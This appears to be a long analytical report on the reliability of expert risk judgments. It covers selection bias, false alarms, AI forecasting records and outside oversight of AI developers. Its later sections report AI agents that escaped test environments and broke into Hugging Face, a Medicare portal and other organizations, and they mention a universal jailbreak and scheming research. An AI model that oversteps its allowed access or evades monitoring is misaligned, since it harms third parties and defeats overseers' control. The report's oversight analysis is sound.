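### Which cases get studied

Selection bias is harder to correct, because it comes from cases that nobody has examined. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from the study of economic growth. Scholars trying to explain rapid growth in developing countries studied successes such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore. These countries' governments had all tightly controlled labor, so many concluded that repressing labor promotes growth. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression statistically accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. When Geddes included developing countries from the rest of the world, many of them slow-growing, the figure fell to 7%, and growth was slightly lower where repression was greater.

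Histories of industrial disasters have the same weakness. In the lead, asbestos, Vioxx and 737 MAX cases, companies controlled much of the best evidence and had a stake in their products being seen as safe. But the same is true of the companies behind most drugs and machines that never caused a disaster. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that this bias matters even to researchers who don't want to generalize beyond their own cases. It certainly matters to governments that use cases as guides. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used cases from consumer products and energy this way in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

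Suppose 1,000 products are suspected of causing harm and 100 of them do. The makers deny harm for 90 of the harmful products and 880 of the 900 harmless ones. A historian who collects only the denials about harmful products will find that all 90 were wrong, although the makers were wrong in about 9% of their 970 denials overall.

This doesn't make the makers good judges. In this example, 10% of the products were harmful, and learning that a maker denies harm lowers the chance that its product is harmful by less than one percentage point. A denial is therefore almost no evidence either way, even though it looks like proof of guilt in the historian's casebook.

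Company files are misleading for a similar reason. Lawsuits mostly open the files of firms that caused harm. Official inquiries have the same bias since, as Baron and Hershey remark, we don't usually set up commissions to study decisions that turned out well. Suppose that employees wrote worried memos about 80 of the 100 harmful products and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. If courts open only the files on harmful products, they will find a memo in 80% of them. But only 80 of the 260 products with a memo (31%) are harmful. That is about three times the 10% rate among all products, so a memo is a good reason to investigate, even though most memos concern harmless products.

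The historical record includes a few firms that judged risk accurately. In 1975, Dow Corning advised its salesmen to wash their oily sample implants. That advice would probably be far more famous if silicone had turned out to cause lupus.

### The search for false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a casebook of hazards that authorities had neglected. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 cases that critics had called overreactions. It counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk wasn't real.

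| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Number |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on saccharin, limits on food irradiation, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 for fear of a blight. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

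Their count doesn't measure how often makers' denials are true, because it includes only cases where a regulator overreacted. Bendectin is among the unregulated alarms, because Merrell withdrew it voluntarily, and breast implants are among the uncertain cases. If every case in those two categories was harmless, the total would rise from 4 of the 88 to 47, or 53%. That is certainly too high, because one of the unregulated alarms was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. But the range is so wide that the answer depends largely on how the cases are classified.

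Other critics thought the classification was biased. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that that version labeled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such criteria.

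The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary regulation, complained on the website Cambridge Network that "high confidence" was a subjective judgment. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. But the Alliance wrongly said that Hansen and Tickner considered the danger of the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine an open question. They had listed it as an alarm without regulation and reported that large studies found no link with autism.

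Most of the 88 cases also came from a few books by critics of regulation, while the agency's editors chose the neglected hazards, so comparing the two collections can't show which kind of mistake is more common. A fair count would start from a list of suspected hazards drawn up before anyone knew which were real.

A false alarm can also be a reasonable judgment. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of flu, and experts unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, which appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in some of them, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision may still have been reasonable, because every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. A better criticism is that an advisory committee never properly discussed one member's suggestion to stockpile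 the vaccine until the virus spread.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases by the six conditions and by result. A dash means that the evidence doesn't show.

| Case | Feedback | Stake toward | Who bears the loss | Who holds the data | Independent verification | Norms | Private judgment | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Weather Service, rain | Within days | Accuracy | The public | Everyone | Anyone can check | Accountability | — | Mostly well calibrated |
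| The Weather Channel, rain | Within days | Alarm | Viewers | Everyone | Anyone can check | — | — | Small chances overstated |
| Stock analysts | Within a year | Mostly reassurance | Investors | Companies, then everyone | Anyone can check | — | — | Often slanted |
| Life insurers, ordinary deaths | Within a year | Accuracy | Insurers | Insurers | Rivals' prices | — | Generally accurate | Generally accurate |
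| Bettors | Minutes to months | Accuracy | Bettors | Mostly everyone | Anyone can check | — | — | Good, except on long shots |
| Insurers before Hurricane Andrew | Decades apart | Low prices | Insurers, then others | Insurers, incomplete | Outside model, ignored | — | Far too low | Far too low |
| Lloyd's, asbestos claims | Decades late | Low estimates | Later investors | Underwriters | Weak audits | — | Probably too low | Too low |
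| Metropolitan Life, asbestos | Decades late | Mixed | Workers and insurer | Manufacturers and insurer | Little | — | Disputed | Disputed |
| Y2K contractors | None after repair | Alarm | Customers | Customers and contractors | Little | — | — | Fault real, size unclear |
| Asilomar biologists | Slow | Mostly reassurance | Everyone | Scientists | Later experiments | Voluntary pause | As stated publicly | Probably too alarmed |
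| Kehoe and Ethyl, lead | Decades late | Reassurance | The public | Industry | None for 40 years | Weak | Wrong, probably sincere | Wrong |
| Asbestos manufacturers | Decades late | Reassurance | Workers | Manufacturers | Late, against resistance | Weak | Right on asbestosis, unclear on cancer | Misleading |
| Merck, Vioxx | Months to years | Reassurance | Patients, later Merck | Merck, partly public | Partial | No registration rule yet | Sincere at first, later doubtful | Risk understated |
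| Boeing, 737 MAX | After crashes | Reassurance | Passengers, later Boeing | Boeing, scattered | Mostly Boeing's staff | Duty to FAA, not kept | Split between teams | Risk understated |
| Gujarat auditors, old rules | Almost none | Reassurance | Neighbors | Auditors | Almost none | Sanctions on paper | Probably knew better | Often false |
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | Repeat readings | Accuracy | Neighbors and auditors | Auditors and colleges | Strong | Sanctions on paper | — | 80% fewer false passes |
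| Rating agencies, corporate bonds | Years, many cases | Reassurance | Investors | Companies and agencies | Little | — | — | Fairly good |
| Rating agencies, CDOs | Too late | Reassurance | Investors | Banks and agencies | In-house only | — | Far too low | Far too low |
| LeMessurier, Citicorp tower | None | Reassurance | Occupants and LeMessurier | LeMessurier | None at first | Duty to report | Alarmed, perhaps too much | Told the owner, reassured the public |
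| Merrell, Bendectin | Slow, many cases | Reassurance | Families | Hospitals | Many outside studies | Weak at launch | — | Right |
| Implant makers, connective-tissue disease | Slow | Reassurance | Patients | Makers and hospitals | Good, but late | Weak | — | Right |
| CERN physicists | Uninformative | Reassurance | Everyone | Everyone | Published calculations | Open publication | As stated publicly | Right, size uncheckable |

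Experts' private judgments and public statements seem to depend on different conditions. Good data helped Johns-Manville recognize asbestosis, but the company still didn't tell its workers. The new rules in Gujarat mainly changed what auditors reported.

The private column also has many gaps, and nobody knows how many makers of safe products privately feared that they were dangerous.

### How good the evidence is

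The cases in the table deserve different weight. Randomized experiments give the best evidence because chance decides who works under which conditions. Comparing the same experts under two conditions comes next, since it rules out differences in skill or character. A comparison before and after a rule change is weaker because other things may have changed too. A single story can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens, and it rarely shows which condition was responsible.

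By this ranking, independent verification has the best support. The Gujarat experiment was randomized, and audit firms that worked under both systems reported fewer passes under the new one. The Italian auditor lottery and the rise in S&P's ratings after it began charging issuers also support this conclusion. But the Gujarat results support the whole package of changes rather than any single part.

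There is also good evidence that the direction of experts' stakes affects their judgments. Debaters randomly assigned a side shifted their beliefs toward it, and banking analysts slanted their forecasts for banks that might hire them but not their forecasts for other banks. The evidence that the size of the stake matters is weaker. An issuer-paid rating agency's ratings diverged more from an investor-paid agency's where the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose, but Moore and colleagues found no significant effect from changing how agents were paid.

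The best evidence that feedback helps experts judge risk accurately comes from comparing the same experts on different tasks, such as weather forecasters predicting rain and hail. But hail may also be harder to predict, so the case for feedback depends largely on Kahneman and Klein's account of how people learn.

There is less evidence that bearing the financial cost of their errors is enough by itself to make experts judge risk accurately. Gujarat's auditors could be paid for accuracy only because repeat measurements checked their reports, and investors at Lloyd's misjudged their risks even though they had unlimited liability.

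The evidence about norms is mixed. Fewer heart trials reported favorable results after registration, but that is only a before-and-after comparison, and randomized experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Nearly everything we know about internal data comes from single cases, mostly disasters.

Some conditions nearly always occur together. If each of the six were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, but the lead and asbestos cases have almost the same one, so we can't tell from them which condition did the most damage. In weather forecasting, forecasters learn from seeing whether it rained, and everyone else can check the forecasts the same way, so feedback and verification are hard to separate.

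Cases with mixed conditions are more useful. Stock analysts get prompt feedback, but their employers reward optimism, and their forecasts are slanted. Insurers before Hurricane Andrew lost money when they were wrong but had seen too few hurricanes to learn from. Rating agencies took issuers' money for both corporate bonds and CDOs, and failed much worse on CDOs, for which they had little history. These cases suggest that neither good feedback nor an incentive to be accurate makes up for the lack of the other.

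A few cases don't fit the pattern. Bettors have nearly every advantage but still overrate long shots. LeMessurier spoke up against his own interest but may have been wrong about the danger. CERN's physicists had no useful feedback but could calculate from well-tested theories. The implant makers worked for decades under much the same conditions as the asbestos manufacturers, but their denial that implants caused connective-tissue disease was correct.

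## What feedback AI experts get on their risk judgments

An estimate of AI risk combines several judgments, and experts learn much sooner whether some of them were right than others. They find out within months whether new models can solve a given set of coding problems, but unless people lose control of AI, they may never find out whether that could have happened. The two conditions for skill, a regular environment and quick feedback, therefore hold for only some parts of the estimate.

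| What the expert is judging | When the outcome is known | How regular the setting is |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI will be | Weeks to years | Fairly steady trends, but tests go out of date |
| How much AI helps people do deliberate harm | Months for a trial, unpredictable for real attacks | Regular for common crimes, not for rare attacks |
| How often autonomous systems cause accidents | Days to months, if someone notices | Changes with each new model |
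| Whether people lose control of AI | Only once it happens | No past cases |

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Experts get plenty of feedback on capabilities because researchers test new models on benchmarks, which are scored sets of test problems. Many experts have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

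That score is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute cautions that the problems change, so models may score lower on later sets. A reader also pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, which means GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is therefore 12% to 62%.

But the institute's other surveys had similar results. In spring 2026 it asked about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

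In an older tournament, held in 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to resolve. On four AI questions, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

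A single burst of progress could have produced all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be. The participants also didn't underestimate technological progress in every field. They were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50.

### Forecasters who expected more

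People who expect AI to transform the world soon have a different record. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

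*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a score predicted to rise by 20 points in a year would rise by 13. The group's later update put the figure at 70% to 90%.

These percentages depend a good deal on method. For 2025, the authors averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. Part of the shortfall also came from a change of opinion rather than an outcome, because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began.

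These forecasters have at least revised their dates in both directions. They moved them later during 2025, but the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a developer would rather keep than its whole staff of software engineers.

The website Metaculus has defended its record on AI questions by showing that it beats naive baselines, but its forecasts, too, have moved later. At the end of 2024, its users' median date for the first general AI system was around 2031. By July 2026, the median had moved to October 2032, so the event was still about as far off as before. This doesn't prove that the earlier date was wrong, since neither date has arrived.

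The best record may belong to 421 people who answered a survey about 2025. Most were fairly junior and had some experience in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI better and cheaper than human workers at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

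| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
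| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Their predictions were good for benchmarks and much worse for effects outside the laboratory. Their one clear overestimate of AI's abilities, on SWE-bench Verified, may not have been much of a mistake. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59% of the 138 problems it had audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a score of 88% may have been nearly out of reach even for a model that solved every problem correctly. *AI 2027* also overestimated scores on this benchmark, and anyone who took that overestimate as evidence that AI progress was slowing would have been relying on bad feedback.

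Vague predictions cause a similar problem. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded ten of its own forecasts from 2025 as 2 hits, 3 misses and 5 "partials", so half received no clear verdict. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before putting the chance at around 6%. Whether a forecast counts as correct could depend on which definition is used.

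### Testing misuse in the laboratory

Researchers can't let people attempt a real biological attack, but they can test whether AI helps beginners with similar laboratory work. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence (about 4 of 77 people), compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group (about 5 of 76).

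Nine successes are far too few to conclude that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut the success rate by almost 80% or nearly tripled it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled those tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

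The novices used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Such a trial takes months to plan, run and write up, while developers release new models every few months. Experts on misuse therefore tend to get feedback after developers have replaced the models tested.

Company risk ratings change faster, but they record a company's opinion of its own models. The 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI attributes the miss mainly to forecasters underestimating how much AI could help non-experts, but some forecasters were also partly guessing what OpenAI would be willing to admit. Practicing on such questions would make someone better at predicting ratings, but not necessarily at predicting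 attacks.

Even a perfect trial would not measure how many people want to attack or how many the police would stop, and the record of real attacks provides little evidence about either. Ten years without a large biological attack are compatible, at the 95% level, with an annual risk as high as about one in four.

### Accidents and who expected them

AI experts have begun to get feedback from accidents caused by autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during its own tests.

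Some AI safety researchers had long expected behavior of this general kind. Their theory of instrumental convergence holds that advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. But in a survey of 111 AI experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

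The surveyed experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn it off, and another that saw future AI as an agent that may resist control. Experts in the first cluster knew less about safety research. That doesn't prove that knowing less made them less worried, because people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the danger. Only about 10% of the invited experts replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship.

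Neither cluster of opinions included a date or a rate, so we can't use the incidents of 2026 to score them. *AI 2027* was more specific and predicted that training agents to write code and browse the web would also make them good hackers. It also predicted that by mid-2026 the leading developer would have protected itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. In its 2026 regrading, the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved credit for such security, since neither was secure against its own agents. The scenario was therefore more accurate about the agents' abilities than about the developers' security.

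It is hard to find an expert who published a probability of serious harm before the incidents and a revised one afterwards. The AI Futures Project's update mostly revised its forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities.

A simple calculation shows roughly how large a revision might be reasonable. Suppose someone gives the "uncontrollable agent" view a 10% chance of being right. She thinks a break-in like this by the end of 2026 had a 60% chance if the view is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The incident triples her odds from 1:9 to 3:9, raising her estimate to 25%. An engineer who thinks careless testing would have caused the same break-in under either view shouldn't change his estimate at all, so the incident could widen their disagreement.

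### Substitutes for experience of losing control

If the break-ins were near misses, we might learn something from them about the larger danger, as the plant engineer learned from six failures of a pressure control how often she relied on her last safeguard. The break-ins show that the containment around a test can fail. They are much weaker evidence about the last safeguard, which is people's ability to notice a problem and shut the system down. That safeguard worked in these cases, but the agents may not have been trying to defeat it.

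The engineer could also rely on next year's valves being like this year's. AI developers change their models and precautions after each incident, so even a thousand successful shutdowns of today's agents wouldn't put a reliable upper bound on how often shutdowns would fail with their successors.

Experts could instead calculate the risk from its parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this in six steps:

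1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every stage and the damage done.
3. Estimate those numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI's abilities, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each number.
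6. Draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges, to get a range for the total damage.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four cyberattacks a year. An attack has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% of attempts succeed. That makes four successful attacks a year, which do $20 million in damage at $5 million each. If AI raises the success rate of the last stage from 10% to 30%, the damage triples to $60 million. But if the experts' estimate for each stage is 1.5 times the true rate, their damage total is about 3.4 times the true figure.

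In cybersecurity, outcomes can show that a risk estimate was wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times the usual damage and damage doesn't rise at all, the model is easy to review. They admit that there is not yet enough data on harm from AI to validate such models properly.

For loss of control, nobody has data on most of the stages, so the model turns the experts' guesses into a probability. The list of stages is also doubtful. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, argue that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how their systems might fail, whereas general-purpose AI operates in settings too open for that. Malcolm Murray co-wrote both papers, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of the method. Two experts can still use a model to find which number they disagree about, even if neither can prove the other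 wrong.

### Whether skill at forecasting carries over

Nobody can score estimates of catastrophe, and the best forecasters of capabilities in the 2022 tournament disagreed about it, so their track records offer little help in judging those estimates. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

This doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over, because the tournament compared people's short-term accuracy with their beliefs about the future, not with whether those beliefs were right. The most and least accurate groups also differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little for a good test. The result still weakens claims that a good short-term record favors the worried side or the calm one. Epoch AI found much the same in the 2025 survey, where people who expected human-level AI by 2030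 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate.

Some experts agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they imply. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland, who expected general AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute studied such disagreements in a pilot survey that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would happen to society if AI passed certain tests of research ability. METR reports significant disagreement about what the measurements imply.

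Forecasters have also had the least practice at predicting what harm will follow from AI's abilities. The 2025 forecasters did worse on revenue and public concern than on benchmarks, though those two could at least be checked against year-end figures. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

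## Who holds the data on AI risk and who checks it

To predict harm from AI, forecasters need to know how often AI systems already misbehave, and frontier developers hold most of that evidence. During 2026 the developers released more of it, often late, and began letting a few outsiders examine it directly.

### What only the developer sees

A developer saves copies of a model throughout its training, so it can trace when an unwanted behavior appeared. It also tests models it may never release, and it can keep logs of the AI agents that run on its own computers. Outsiders learn about most of this from documents the developer writes, such as system cards, which describe the tests it ran on a new model.

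| Evidence | What the developer can examine | What usually reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Saved copies of the model, training data, records of corrections | A general description in the system card |
| Unreleased models | The models themselves | Little, except to a few invited testers |
| Logs of internal agents | Full transcripts | Extracts, usually after an incident |
| Incident records | Every incident it has noticed | Incidents that it or a victim discloses |

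According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users. They could type in questions and read the answers, but they couldn't examine the training or the company's internal records. System cards often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company answered that it used outside organizations but preferred not to identify them, so outsiders can't ask those organizations what the company allowed them to see.

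Reports about released products also miss some of the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers its released models but only some risks from models it uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so an accurate report on OpenAI's public products could have left them out.

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, because details of a model's weaknesses or design could help criminals or competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept this and propose that companies show confidential evidence to trusted auditors, who would publish their conclusions.

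But companies also keep quiet about things that are merely embarrassing. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize Microsoft for patching the problem without ever publishing a report on its cause. The chatbot couldn't directly hurt anyone, so the incident was a low-risk chance to learn how a model goes wrong, but only Microsoft could investigate it.

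### What developers disclosed in 2026, and when

Three cases from 2026 differ in who noticed the problem and how long the news took to get out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents entered an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September 10, when OpenAI told the government |
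| Anthropic's models breached three organizations | From April | Unclear | July 30, from Anthropic |

OpenAI maintains that it learned of the first attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against the company on November 16. If so, OpenAI wasn't concealing the attack in mid-July. It didn't know what its own agents had done, which suggests its monitoring was inadequate. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping from the test environment.

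OpenAI was fairly candid about this attack afterwards. It published a technical report in August and let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They reported on August 26 that about 700 agents had taken part. But the researchers had spent only six days at the company, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people dividing these among themselves over six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each. The researchers therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the material, and warned that these had much worse judgment than human researchers.

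The Medicare case looks worse. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly knew about the hack in August, so it waited at least ten days, and perhaps nearly six weeks, before telling the government. Some delay is reasonable while engineers work out what happened, but a government that runs a health service needs to know about a possible intrusion before the investigation ends, since it may have to protect people's records.

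Anthropic announced its three breaches itself, more than three months after the first. The dates don't show whether it was slow to notice them or slow to report them.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On September 16 OpenAI published a new policy on disclosing such incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

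California says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations, and an attorney general who is suing a company has a stake in making it look evasive. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The company also complained that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

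The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many tests OpenAI ran. It also includes only the incidents OpenAI noticed. Outsiders with access to the logs could estimate how many the company missed. Suppose they search independently and find 20 incidents, of which 16 are already on the company's list of 80. The company caught 80% of the incidents they found, which suggests a total of about 100. If only 10 of the 20 are on the list, the total is probably nearer 160. Both estimates would be too low if the outsiders and the company used the same monitoring software, because they would tend to miss the same incidents.

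### Invited inspectors

The UK AI Security Institute has public money and expert staff, but developers submit their models to it voluntarily. When it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of forbidden request, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly check the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. The test was still useful because it found a weakness that OpenAI then worked on, but OpenAI decided whether the fix was good enough.

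In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic announced in October that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on AI risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model design. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

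Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which also pays it directly for the evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. The article also mentions an open letter in which several evaluators objected to such ties and asked that anyone embedded in a lab have no other major dealings with it.

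OpenAI's program is more restrictive. On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for success). OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed.
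- Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

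None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They also can't read the company's internal chat. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects to this in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. She adds that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

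Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research that engineers switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential. This right makes concealment more awkward, since readers will notice that something is missing even if they can't tell what it is.

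OpenAI answers critics by pointing out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Giving four groups some access to training data and unreleased models is a real improvement on limiting testers to the public product. But the program falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

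### Checks with and without legal force

A company that voluntarily lets in an outside inspector can usually withdraw that access. On September 29, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that these steps are voluntary. The accord has no legal force, and it does not settle who should pay the evaluators or how much they should see.

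The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, evaluate their models itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table scores these arrangements on the features that mattered in the audits of Gujarat's factories. A dash means that the evidence doesn't show.

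| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The government, with the developer's consent | British taxpayers | Some models before release | The developer decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | — | Nearly what an employee sees | METR can publish; Anthropic decides |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | — | Anthropic decides |
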